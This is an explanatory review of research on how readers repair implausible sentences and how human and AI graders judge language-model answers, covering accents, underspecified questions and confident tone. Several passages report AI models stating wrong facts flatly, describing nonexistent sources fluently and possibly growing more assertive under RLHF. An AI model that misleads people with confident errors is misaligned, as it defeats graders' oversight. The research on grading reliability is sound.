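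The surrounding sentences affect how often readers correct an implausible one. When Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi added spelling mistakes and missing words to the surrounding sentences, people corrected the implausible ones more often. When they added more implausible sentences, people corrected them less often, presumably because they decided that implausible meanings were normal in this material. However, the experiments behind that second result differed in length and used different people. Chen, Washington and Gibson (2025) removed both differences in *The Influence of Prior Semantic Knowledge in Noisy Channel Interpretation* and still found that people who met more implausible sentences read them more literally. The first result has also held up. In *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia*, readers drew more non-literal meanings after practice sentences that contained errors.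 The open-science organisation FORRT lists one further successful replication of the 2013 paper, from a series of student projects, in its replication atlas entry *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*.

A grader who has just read a batch of answers full of typing errors should therefore be more willing to correct the next one, while a grader who has just read a batch of neatly written absurdities should take the next one more literally.

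### Listeners correct a foreign accent more

Listeners expect more grammatical mistakes from someone who is speaking a second language, so they should correct more of what that person says. Gibson, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Don’t Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, tested this by varying the speaker's accent. An Israeli man with near-native English and a Canadian actor who could put on a strong Hindi accent each recorded the sentences with and without an accent, so the researchers could compare accented and unaccented speech from the same man.

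They recruited 960 people online for three experiments and analysed the answers of 840, all native speakers of American English. Each person heard 20 implausible sentences from one man, mixed with 60 other sentences from the other man, who spoke without an accent. The table gives the percentage of answers in which listeners replaced the literal meaning with the sensible one.

| Sentence | Israeli, accent | Israeli, no accent | Canadian, accent | Canadian, no accent |
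|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother gave the candle the daughter | 69.6 | 47.1 | 57.2 | 38.5 |
| The mother gave the daughter to the candle | 46.7 | 24.5 | 33.4 | 21.2 |
| The businessman benefited the tax law | 43.4 | 30.7 | 37.7 | 19.2 |
| The tax law benefited from the businessman | 29.5 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 7.8 |
| The ball kicked the girl | 9.4 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| The girl was kicked by the ball | 10.3 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

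In all four constructions that one small word can fix, listeners repaired the sentence more often when the speaker had an accent. With the two speakers combined, repair rates ranged from 12.9% for the sentence about the tax law that benefited from the businessman, spoken without an accent, to 64.2% for the one about the mother who gave the candle the daughter, spoken with an accent. The accent did not reliably change the rate for the active and passive sentences about the ball, which need two changes. Listeners still gave those sentences the sensible meaning about 4% to 10% of the time.

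Listeners mostly heard the strange sentences correctly and then took the speaker to mean something else. When Gibson and colleagues had another 480 people type what they heard, errors stayed below 2% except for sentences like "gave the candle the daughter", where they reached 3.4% without an accent and 5.9% with one. Mishearing at those rates can't explain a repair rate of 64.2%.

The researchers then repeated all three experiments with 807 new people, this time including plausible sentences from the accented speaker, in case listeners had been reacting to the fact that everything he said was implausible. The accent again increased repair in the same constructions, though sometimes by less. For the sentence about the candle and the daughter, the Canadian's accent raised repair only from about 47% to 51%. In 2026 Chen and colleagues replicated the accent effect and found that listeners are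 similarly lenient towards people with language disorders, according to FORRT's atlas entry *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*.

These experiments leave little doubt that listeners replace implausible meanings with plausible ones. Nobody rated the sentences, so the experiments don't show whether listeners think better of what they heard as a result. There is some reason to expect the reverse. Gibson and colleagues point out that in earlier research people judged speakers with foreign accents less credible, less intelligent and less educated. Listeners can mentally correct a sentence and still think less of the person who said it.

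"Some people have noses with two nostrils" is true but oddly weak, since nearly everyone does. Native English speakers rated the meaning of such sentences higher when they believed a non-native speaker had produced them. The effect was larger in people who tended to take "some" to mean "not all", who would normally object to these sentences. But the raters may just have been making allowances for limited English rather than reading more into the sentence.

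### What the question adds

Listeners in the 2017 study were told to answer "according to what you think the speaker intended". That is fair in a study of communication, but it encourages people to look beyond the literal words. Even without that instruction, a question can suggest a sensible meaning that the reader had not yet thought of.

Kane and Slevc, in *Evidence for integration of noisy linguistic evidence and prior expectations depends on the task*, tested this with sentences like "The cook baked a cake Lucy". In their first experiment, people answered questions such as "Did the cake receive something?" and showed the familiar pattern of fewer literal answers for the implausible sentences. In the second, people heard the same sentences and typed them out. Some still changed implausible sentences to the sensible wording, but this happened much less often, and comparing the two experiments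 gave strong evidence of a real difference. Part of what looks like a correction made while listening therefore happens afterwards, when people consider the question.

Graders nearly always have a question in front of them, such as "Does the answer tell the user how to get to Boston tonight?" With the train answer, that question itself supplies "Boston" and "tonight". An open question, such as "What did the answer tell the user?", reveals less.

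People repair implausible sentences even when warned to expect them. Bader and Meng ran five experiments in German, where the form of "the" can mark a noun as subject or object, and the object can come first. "Den Dackel hat der Knochen gegessen" means that the bone has eaten the dachshund. A reader only has to swap "den" and "der" to make the sentence sensible and give it the more common word order. In the last experiment, the researchers told people beforehand that they would see implausible sentences and have to correct them, but people still answered questions about sentences like this one correctly only 53.9% of the time.

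In the same experiment, how often the German readers swapped the nouns to make sense of a sentence depended on their task. They rarely did so when answering questions about ordinary subject-first sentences and passives. When asked to correct the sentences, they swapped the nouns in 78% of the corrections to subject-first sentences and 80% of those to passives. Bader and Meng suspect that readers in a laboratory assume someone wrote the nonsense on purpose, which raises the prior probability of the implausible meaning and makes readers less likely to correct it. They think people outside the laboratory would usually treat "The bone ate the dachshund" as an accidental error.

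If they are right, laboratory figures could understate how readily people correct ordinary text. Graders fall between laboratory participants and ordinary readers, because they expect some bad answers but have no reason to think anyone planted the errors.

### How many animals did Moses take on the Ark?

Another possible explanation for many of these results is that people don't read very carefully. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", even though most of them know that it was Noah in the biblical story.

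The psychologists Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this Moses illusion in 1981. They warned people that some questions might be distorted and unanswerable before asking four distorted ones. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reports that people who knew the relevant facts still gave the "Moses" answer 52.3% of the time. In a second study, Erickson and Mattson moved the wrong name to the front ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark") and asked whether the statement was true or false. The rate fell to 26.5%. The name's more prominent position probably helped, but the change from a question to a true-or-false judgment may also have contributed.

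The usual explanation is that people build a "good enough" picture of a sentence and stop there. Moses is an Old Testament figure, which fits a question about the Ark, so people answer "two" without noticing the wrong name. *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* also discusses a stranger example, "More people have been to Russia than I have". People tend to rate that sentence as perfectly acceptable, but when asked what it means, they are surprised to find they can't say. The sentence has no coherent meaning because it compares a number of people with a number of visits.

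A noisy-channel model of reading can't easily explain why readers approved that sentence, because their approval didn't depend on finding a better meaning for it. They gave it a good mark without understanding it, so a researcher who saw only the ratings might wrongly conclude that they had charitably repaired its meaning.

The Moses question is harder to classify because readers answer "two" whether they repair the error or miss it. They might notice the name, decide that the speaker meant Noah and answer helpfully, or they might never compare the name with the story. Asking them afterwards whether anything was wrong with the question can help to separate the two cases, but a reader who corrected the name without noticing will also say no.

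Some evidence suggests that readers weigh a sentence's literal meaning against the chance that it contains an error, rather than just skimming for the gist. If they only skimmed, they should correct a sentence in which a ball kicks a girl about as readily as one in which a candle receives a daughter, yet they almost always take the ball sentence literally. Skimming also doesn't easily explain why listeners pay so much attention to whether the speaker has an accent. Readers also seem to know which kinds of mistake are common. *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics* develops the theory for sentences with several possible repairs, such as "The gift for the children are under the bed", and relates the repairs people choose to the errors speakers actually make.

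But *A drift–diffusion decomposition of conditions that influence shallow (“good enough”) processing of heard sentences* found that listeners tended to give fewer literal answers when their instructions stressed speed over accuracy. Degrading the sound tended to have the same effect, which either account would predict. Bader and Meng accept that people may use both methods, relying more on one or the other depending on the sentence, and say that researchers still need a way to tell which produced a given misreading.

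Giving graders more time per answer should help them catch mistakes like the Moses error. It may do little for mistakes like the candle sentence, because a patient reader who considers what the speaker probably meant will often make the same correction.

### What to expect from polished AI prose

None of the experiments so far used text from a language model, so applying their results to AI answers is an inference. Current models spell correctly and rarely drop a word. A reader who has noticed this should think a slip very unlikely, as with the careful speaker in the worked example, and so should correct a model's wording less often than a person's. If a fluent model writes "The businessman benefited the tax law", the reader has some reason to wonder whether the sentence is meant literally.

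The same reasoning doesn't stop graders from filling the gaps that Grice described. A grader who assumes that the 14:05 train goes to Boston adds to the answer without changing or contradicting its words, so they can make this assumption even if they believe the model rarely makes slips. If readers seldom need to fix a model's wording, most of their repairs will probably be assumptions about the context and what the model knows, such as whether it looked at a timetable. A confident tone may encourage them to assume that it did.

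Readers are less likely to correct a strange sentence when the writing is polished, but they still correct wording that can't be right. Suppose the model writes "There is a train at 41:05", and the reader thinks there is one chance in 100,000 that a writer would mean such a time. Even with the careful writer's slip rate of 0.002, the formula gives a probability of over 99% that the writer meant something else.

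One study seems to contradict the inference directly. Brehm, Jackson and Miller (2019), in *Speaker-specific processing of anomalous utterances*, had people read "emails" with grammatical errors such as "The key to the cabinets were shiny", then asked them about the meaning. The study attributed the emails to writers of standard American English, second-language writers or speakers of a regional dialect. Readers sometimes concluded that there was more than one key, and they did so most often when the writer was said to use standard English, not when the writer was said to be a second-language writer, as the accent experiments would suggest.

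The result may reflect how readers chose to fix the sentence, since they could either add an "s" to "key" or change "were" to "was". Brehm and colleagues suggest that readers who think they misread the sentence tend to change the noun, while readers who blame the writer tend to change the verb. A reader who changes the verb still reports one key, so the researchers would count that as a literal reading. On this explanation, readers also corrected the second-language writers, but in a way the question couldn't detect.

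Readers who trust a writer's English may blame themselves when a sentence doesn't make sense, and look for a reading that makes the writer right. It would be awkward for AI oversight if graders did this with a fluent model, but nobody has shown that they do. The idea that polished wording makes graders more forgiving is therefore a guess, which is a reason not to rely on it when designing a grading task.

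These results are also hard to apply to AI answers because people learned which slips to expect from other people, who drop words, swap them or choose the wrong one. Language models make other kinds of errors, such as describing a nonexistent source fluently and in detail. A reader who knows what slips people make has no particular reason to suspect such a passage.

### The same sentence with an AI's name on it

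Researchers can test the effect of the author more directly by changing only who supposedly wrote the text. A team in Hong Kong did this while recording electrical activity from readers' scalps. They looked at two signals, each named for its direction and timing. The N400 is a dip in voltage about 400 milliseconds after a word that doesn't fit the meaning so far, like "sour" in "The Dutch trains are sour". The dip is deeper when the reader expects the word less. The P600 is a rise that starts around 600 milliseconds after a word, typically when the grammar breaks down or the reader has trouble fitting the sentence together. Researchers measure both signals in microvolts (millionths of a volt) and compare readers' responses to the faulty sentence and a normal one.

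In the first experiment, 58 native speakers of Mandarin read sentences one phrase at a time. Half of the sentences contained something absurd, such as a person setting the moon instead of the clock. The researchers told 29 of the readers that a language model had produced the sentences, and told the other 29 that people had. To make the language model story believable, they let the first group chat with GPT-4 for about three minutes beforehand. After each sentence, readers pressed a key to say whether it made sense.

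The second experiment, with 56 new readers, tested a grammatical fault. The researchers combined the Mandarin particle *guo*, which marks something as a past experience, with words like "tomorrow". The result resembles "Tomorrow, Xiaoming ate a hamburger." This time readers judged whether each sentence was well formed.

| Fault and signal | Readers told "a person wrote this" | Readers told "a language model wrote this" |
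|---|---|---|
| Absurd meaning, N400 | −1.13 µV | −0.57 µV |
| Absurd meaning, P600 | 0.94 µV | 1.75 µV |
| Faulty grammar, P600 | 0.04 µV | 0.87 µV |

Absurd meanings produced an N400 about half as large, and a P600 nearly twice as large, when readers thought a model had written the sentences. The team suggests that readers expect language models to get facts wrong, so nonsense surprises them less, but that they then work harder to make sense of it. Faulty grammar produced a P600 only in the group that believed a model had written the text, which the team attributes to high expectations of a model's grammar.

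The grammar result is weaker because the difference between the groups was only marginally significant and depends partly on the absence of a P600 in readers who thought a person had written the sentences. Earlier studies found a P600 for the same mistake when nobody mentioned the author. The team suggests that telling readers that a person wrote the sentences may have led them to expect human errors.

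The researchers described readers in the first experiment as more accommodating towards the model's nonsense, but the readers' own judgments are evidence that they were not charitably accepting it. They pressed the wrong key on only about 4% of trials, so even if every mistake was accepting an absurd sentence, they accepted only about 8% of the absurd sentences. The researchers also left those trials out of the analysis, so the smaller N400 comes from sentences that readers judged to be nonsense. With grammar, readers were wrong about 10% of the time, and the researchers dropped those trials too.

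A reader could guess that "moon" should have been "clock" and still press the key for nonsense, because the sentence as written was nonsense. The larger P600 might reflect such a guess, since some researchers treat the P600 as a sign that a reader is correcting an error. If that is right, the grammar result counts against the argument from polish, because it would mean that people do more correcting when they think a model made the mistake. But the P600 also appears when readers struggle with a sentence and fail to make sense of it. Nobody asked these readers what they thought the writer had meant, so the experiment can't show whether they repaired anything, only that whatever they did had little effect on their verdicts.

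Chládková, Svoboda and Filip (2026), in *Who Wrote the Story?*, found a similar reduction in Czech with longer texts. Thirty-eight people read two stories in the style of fairy tales. They were told that AI had generated one and a person had written the other, but people had written both. A quarter of the sentences ended in a word that made no sense. These endings produced a large N400, about 3 microvolts more negative than normal endings did, and the effect was somewhat smaller in the story labelled as AI-generated. Every reader saw both labels, so the difference can't come from differences between two groups of readers, which is a risk in the Hong Kong design.

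Chládková and colleagues explain the effect by prediction. Readers normally anticipate upcoming words, and a word that breaks a strong expectation produces a large N400. If people think AI stories are less coherent, they may predict less, so a senseless ending violates a weaker expectation. A result from Hong Kong fits this explanation. At the end of that experiment, readers rated how closely a language model's knowledge resembles a person's. Those who saw a closer resemblance had a larger N400 to nonsense attributed to a model, perhaps because they had expected it to make sense.

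Low expectations of this kind are nearly the opposite of charity. In the noisy-channel account, a charitable reader changes the words to match what they are confident the speaker meant, but a reader who has stopped predicting what the speaker will say lacks that confidence. A grader with a low opinion of AI might read that the user should "set the moon" for six, feel no surprise, and mark the answer wrong.

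## Graders who must guess what the questioner wanted

The right answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on who is asking, even though the question is clearly worded. A language model might reply that coffee contains antioxidants and keeps people alert, which would suit a healthy student but could mislead someone with high blood pressure. A grader who reads the exchange later doesn't know which of them asked, and has to either imagine an asker or grade the answer without considering one.

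An underspecified question like this one leaves out facts about the asker or the purpose that a good answer depends on. The readers who gave the candle to the daughter changed what the speaker had said, whereas a grader reading the coffee question may fill in the missing facts and then mark the answer by how well it suits the completed question. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) compares graders who receive the missing facts with graders who don't.

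### How many test questions leave something out

The researchers sampled 3,580 questions from five benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. GPT-4o labeled the questions by type and could give one question several labels.

| Label | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76.2% |
| Subjective | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 18.7% |
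| Incomplete | What is the best team in the league? | 18.3% |
| Ambiguous | What is a transformer? | 1.9% |
| Closed-ended | What is the capital of France? | 27.5% |

Probably fewer than three quarters of the questions are like the one about coffee, because "open-ended" means only that many detailed answers would do. One decent summary of mRNA research, for example, could serve most of the people who ask for it. A better estimate comes from the next stage of the study, in which three language models each classified the questions by whether knowing more about the asker would help. All three marked 1,881 questions, or 53%, as ones where it would.

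The number of questions judged ambiguous also depends on how hard someone looks for other interpretations. GPT-4o labeled fewer than 2% of the questions ambiguous. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) uses a set of real Google queries, about 56% of which human annotators found ambiguous after searching for alternative interpretations. The two sets contain different questions, so the figures don't conflict, but a grader who isn't looking for a second interpretation may well overlook it.

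### Inventing an asker

Malaviya and colleagues could not ask the original users what they had meant, so they had language models invent the missing facts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote up to ten follow-up questions for every underspecified question, each with a set of possible answers. For someone baking a pumpkin pie for the first time, the follow-ups cover dietary restrictions, the number of servings and the time available. The researchers picked one model's list at random and kept only the follow-ups that all three models considered important, which left about nine per question. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each follow-up so that the answers together described a consistent person, such as a vegan with two hours to spare.

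A group of 251 people recruited online checked the lists for 154 of the questions. Most reviewers agreed that about 76% of the follow-ups were important and about 90% of the answer sets were realistic. That is reassuring, though models may still treat more facts as important than people do. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three human annotators marked about 20% of users' attributes as relevant to a request, while AI judges (language models used as graders) marked 40% to 60%.

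The study then compared three pairs of models in three settings:

- **No context.** The models answered the bare question, and graders saw only the question and the two answers.
- **Context for graders only.** The models again answered the bare question, but graders also saw the follow-up questions with the asker's answers.
- **Context for both.** The models saw the follow-ups before answering, and the graders saw them too.

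Three people judged the answers to each of 100 questions for every pair and setting, which makes 2,700 ratings. They chose the better answer or declared a tie, and explained why. Five AI judges did the same for each pair.

Only the middle setting bears on graders' inferences, because there the graders had more information than in the first setting but the models did not. But the graders' task also changed. People with the context marked whether each answer satisfied each follow-up before choosing between the answers, and the AI judges were instructed to favour the answer that used more of the context. Any difference might come from the context or from the new procedure, and the study has no group that followed the procedure without the context.

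### What changed when graders knew more

Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the share of votes that matched the majority, so a two-to-one split counts as 67%. Human agreement was between 66% and 71% without context. It rose by 3 to 5 percentage points when only the graders had the context, and by 3 to 9 points when the models had it too. Only one of these six increases was statistically significant: the comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Llama 3.1 405B when both graders and models had the context. Agreement among AI judges rose by 8 to 11 points when only the judges had the context and by 3 to 11 points when the models had it too, all significant increases.

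Human graders without context agreed about as often as people choosing at random would, and graders with context agreed only a little more often. Three people tossing coins to choose between two answers would average 75% on this measure, or about 69% if each also declared a tie one time in ten. Agreement was higher, at 77% to 83%, on questions where one answer satisfied more of the follow-ups than the other.

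The next table shows how often each model won. The first number in each cell belongs to the first model named, and ties make up the rest.

| Models | Judges | No context | Context for graders only | Context for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o v Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| | AI | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
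| | AI | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B v Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | AI | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

Malaviya and colleagues found that context can reverse the ranking of two models, but human graders reversed a ranking only when the models had seen the context too. In that condition, GPT-4o overtook Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Gemma overtook Jamba. Because the graders were now judging different answers, the reversals may only mean that GPT-4o and Gemma made better use of the information about the asker. They are not evidence that graders had been filling gaps wrongly.

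People did change their verdicts somewhat on the answers to the bare question. Claude's lead over Llama shrank from 21 points to 9, and ties rose from 4% to 18%. Part of that could be chance, since each percentage is based on at most 100 questions. Individual verdicts may also have changed in both directions and cancelled out in the totals. Or perhaps both models' answers were written for much the same asker, so the context counted equally for or against both.

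The AI judges did reverse two rankings in the middle setting and broke a tie in the third pair. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, found a much larger effect when they told AI judges which kind of user to judge for. They compared GPT-5.1 with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on ordinary coding problems. One of the models won 3% of the comparisons when the judges were judging for a beginner and 91% when they were judging for an advanced programmer. Both models were also on the panel of judges, but that can't easily explain the difference. An AI judge's verdict can therefore depend almost entirely on the user it is told to judge for. *Contextualized Evaluations* provides much weaker evidence of such an effect in people.

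The graders' written reasons also changed when they had the context. The share that cited surface features such as style, length or tone fell by 5 to 7 points, and more of them cited relevance, correctness or completeness. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that graders without context reward an answer for looking adequate. Some of the fall, however, occurred because "adherence to the context" counted as a reason about content, and graders without context couldn't have given it.

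### Whom the default answer suits

A model given only a question also has to assume something about the asker. To find out what, Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o answer questions without context, then had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate, from 1 to 5, how relevant each answer would be to various kinds of people. The answers suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than they suited experts. They also seemed to suit people from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults.

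Human raters checked 75 of the questions. Their ratings correlated fairly well with Gemini's on age (0.65) and culture (0.53) but weakly on income (0.28). Malaviya and colleagues want stronger agreement before anyone relies on the pattern.

If the pattern holds, it could make graders' assumptions very hard to notice. Most of the study's human graders lived in the United States or Britain. If one of them reads the coffee question and pictures somebody much like herself, an answer written for such a person will seem to fit, and nothing will prompt her to ask what it would mean for a reader with high blood pressure. This remains a guess because nobody asked the graders whom they had pictured.

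### Other reasons to disagree

When two graders prefer different answers, they may have imagined different askers, or they may have different tastes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two large collections of human ratings, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of answers. They counted a pair as diverging if graders preferred different answers and at least one felt strongly, which was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs and listed the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

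| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

One user typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One model described itself in the first person as a robust and scalable server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Both interpretations are reasonable, and a grader's preference depends on how the grader interpreted the request.

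Missing facts about the asker probably cause more disagreement than the roughly 20% classified as "underspecified task". Graders who differ over how technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be may be picturing askers who know different amounts of physics. Disagreements over length are harder to classify. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and the other 53. A grader who chose the short answer may have pictured someone in a shop, or may dislike long answers. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the texts without interviewing the graders, so their percentages can't separate different assumptions about the asker from different tastes.

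Some disagreement would remain even if graders knew everything about the asker, because people don't reliably repeat even their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose which of two answers they would prefer to receive, then repeated 75 of those choices three days later without seeing their earlier picks. They preferred the same answer only 68% of the time, and 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better.

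*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives another explanation, which doesn't depend on graders imagining an asker. When answers have both strengths and weaknesses, graders may judge by whichever feature stands out, and when they have no real opinion, they may pick an answer because the task requires a choice. Such a grader leaves the gap in the coffee question unfilled rather than filling it wrongly.

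### Judging your own question

The person who asked a question doesn't have to guess what it left out. *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013) compared askers with strangers as judges of search results. Paid assessors submitted real searches from their own Google histories, then saw pairs of result lists for their own searches and for other people's. In five experiments, the researchers had deliberately made one list worse, so they knew which was better on average.

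Owners picked the better list more often than strangers in all five, and the difference was significant in three. In one of those three, the worse list came from deleting the search's third word, which turned "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" into "Chase Freedom double warranty". The researchers calculated that they would have needed 24 owners or 43 strangers to show that the full search gave better results. The gaps in score were small, though, at most about 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. Chouldechova and Mease also cite an earlier finding by Ellen Voorhees that using authors or non-authors as judges made little difference to how search systems ranked against each other. The human rankings in *Contextualized Evaluations* also changed little when only the graders had the context.

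They also describe a study by Law and colleagues that comes closer to showing what strangers assume. Some assessors chose which searches to judge, and others were assigned the same searches at random. The assessors recorded what they thought each search was for, and could revise this after judging the web pages. Those who had chosen their searches revised it less often. So assessors who knew less about a search still formed an idea of what the searcher wanted, and the pages sometimes changed it. If graders of AI answers do this too, an answer about antioxidants could lead a grader to assume the asker is curious about antioxidants, which would make the answer look well chosen.

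*PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate a computer for a user, found a similar gap between insiders and outsiders, but with a simulated insider. A language model that knows the user's full need plays the user and then rates the result. Two human annotators who saw the conversation and the outcome, but not the hidden original task, agreed more with an outside AI judge than with the simulated user. The simulated user's ratings were better at separating successful tasks from failed ones.

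A developer can also remove the need to guess by changing what graders judge. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), graders rated answers to preset questions and then to their own, with instructions to go only by their own preferences. A grader who follows them can judge the coffee answer as a coffee drinker. The rating then records whether the answer suits the grader, which may not help the person who first asked.

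The model could instead ask a clarifying question. "Do you have high blood pressure?" is a sensible reply to the coffee question, but graders may not reward it. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge gave answers covering several interpretations an average of 8.5 out of 10, and clarifying questions 6.9. Zhang, Knox and Choi did not measure this in people, but they suspect that human graders have a similar bias towards "complete but presumptuous answers", because graders compare single replies and never see what the user would have said next.

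### Whether missing facts raise the score

Even if graders do imagine who asked the question, their marks aren't necessarily too high. Most of these studies had graders choose between two answers, and being equally generous to both doesn't affect the choice. The studies therefore can't show whether a grader overrated both coffee answers.

In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) had crowdworkers rate the relevance and usefulness of replies from task-oriented dialogue systems, which help users complete a particular job. Crowdworkers who saw less of the preceding conversation gave more positive ratings. This is the most direct evidence here that missing context raises people's ratings.

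AI judges also approve of too much when they judge on a user's behalf. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked 26 language models to predict from transcripts whether users of a Chinese assistant had been satisfied. All 26 were biased towards yes. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the good experiences but only 62% of the bad ones. Only one of three changes to the instructions helped consistently. Telling the models to work out what kind of user they were dealing with before judging raised accuracy by about 4.5 points on average. But many of the users' complaints were about wordiness or a lack of feeling, which the models may not have recognised as faults.

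Similarly, the crowdworkers may have given higher ratings because they couldn't see the evidence of an error, rather than because they guessed what the user wanted. Suppose a user tells a booking assistant that she doesn't eat fish, and three turns later it recommends a sushi bar. A crowdworker who sees only the last exchange may give the recommendation full marks, either because he assumed that she likes sushi or because he assumed nothing and missed the error. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask him what he thought the user wanted before showing him the rest of the conversation.

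## Confident answers and the factual errors graders miss

Even a grader who knows what the user wanted may be unable to tell from an answer whether its facts are right. One language model, asked how to make sloe gin, listed "500g of sloes (prune plums)" among the ingredients. Sloes are the fruit of the blackthorn, and prune plums are a different fruit. A grader could look this up in a minute, but the model stated the error as flatly as it listed the litre of gin, so nothing in the recipe gives the grader a reason to check.

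That recipe appears in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), which tested whether a confident tone makes graders miss factual errors. The models in the study are now several generations old, but its main findings are about how people read.

### Ten kinds of error and one overall score

The first experiment asked what a single quality score captures. Four models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions, and the researchers added reference texts for the same tasks, which made 900 texts in all. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text had any of ten faults:

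- harmful or offensive content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting like a person, or offering to do things a chatbot can't do
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring instructions about format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- misrepresenting information in the request (inconsistency)
- self-contradiction

The list draws partly on Grice's maxims. Repetition, for example, breaks the maxim of Quantity, and a factual error breaks the maxim of Quality.

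A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The error-checkers also gave overall scores, and for almost every type of fault, their scores were more closely tied to it than the second group's were. Looking for particular faults had primed them to give those faults more weight, so it mattered that the groups were separate.

Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each fault lowered the second group's scores. They used lasso regression, a statistical method that gives zero weight to factors that add little to the prediction. Six of the ten faults received some weight, and the four that received none were also the rarest. Refusals lowered the scores most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered them much less.

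Graders may care more about whether an answer is true than the regression suggests. The regression relied on the first group's error marks, and that group agreed less on factual errors than on any other fault. Agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When a fault is measured badly, its estimated weight tends to come out too small. The second group also wasn't told to check facts, and they couldn't lower a score for errors they didn't know about.

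### Hidden instructions to sound sure

In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models one of four style instructions: be cautious and uncertain, as if you don't know the topic; be authoritative and persuasive; use simple words, as if speaking to a child; or use the technical language of an expert. A fifth set of answers had no extra instruction. The crowdworkers saw the answers, 1,500 in total, but not the instructions.

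Separate groups again judged errors and overall quality, and a third group rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The researchers told the error-checkers to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers marked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error.

The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the table leaves refusals out. It gives the percentage of answers marked as containing each error.

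| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistencies: crowd | Inconsistencies: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple words | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex words | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

Crowd graders marked the most factual errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, but Hosking and colleagues found fewer errors in the cautious answers than in the assertive ones. They noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

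The researchers' percentages come from only 300 examples spread over five instructions, or about 60 each. The figures fit roughly 6 factual errors in the cautious answers, 12 in the ordinary ones and 14 in the assertive ones. The evidence that assertive answers really contained more errors is therefore weak. Chance could also explain why the crowd marked fewer errors than the researchers in the cautious answers, but it can't plausibly explain a gap as wide as 2.2% against 24.6%. The researchers admit that their own marks are not strictly unbiased.

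Answers rated more assertive also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation between complexity and quality was 0.53. These correlations don't show whether assertiveness raises the score or whether good answers sound more assertive. Graders rated assertiveness by answering "How assertive and persuasive is the response?" Good answers are usually more persuasive, so part of the 0.68 may come from the question's wording.

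If graders reward assertiveness, training on their preferences could make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues compared two models and offered the result as preliminary evidence. At the same level of rated quality, answers from Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), sounded more assertive than answers from Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF. But the models also differ in size, data and developer, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. A proper test would train the same model with and without RLHF.

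### What a flat statement implies

Someone who hears "Use 500 grams of sloes" and assumes the speaker is following Grice's maxim of Quality can infer that the speaker has grounds for the figure, such as a recipe or experience. Adding "but I'm guessing" cancels that inference. When given the cautious instruction, Command began its answer with "I don't know much about making sloe gin", which gives the reader a reason to check the rest.

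On this account, a plain statement should reassure people about as much as an emphatic one, because it already implies that the speaker has good reason to believe it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They showed 25 people questions about the capitals of little-known countries, each with a reply from an AI called Marvin that was cut off before the answer, such as "I think it's...". People then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

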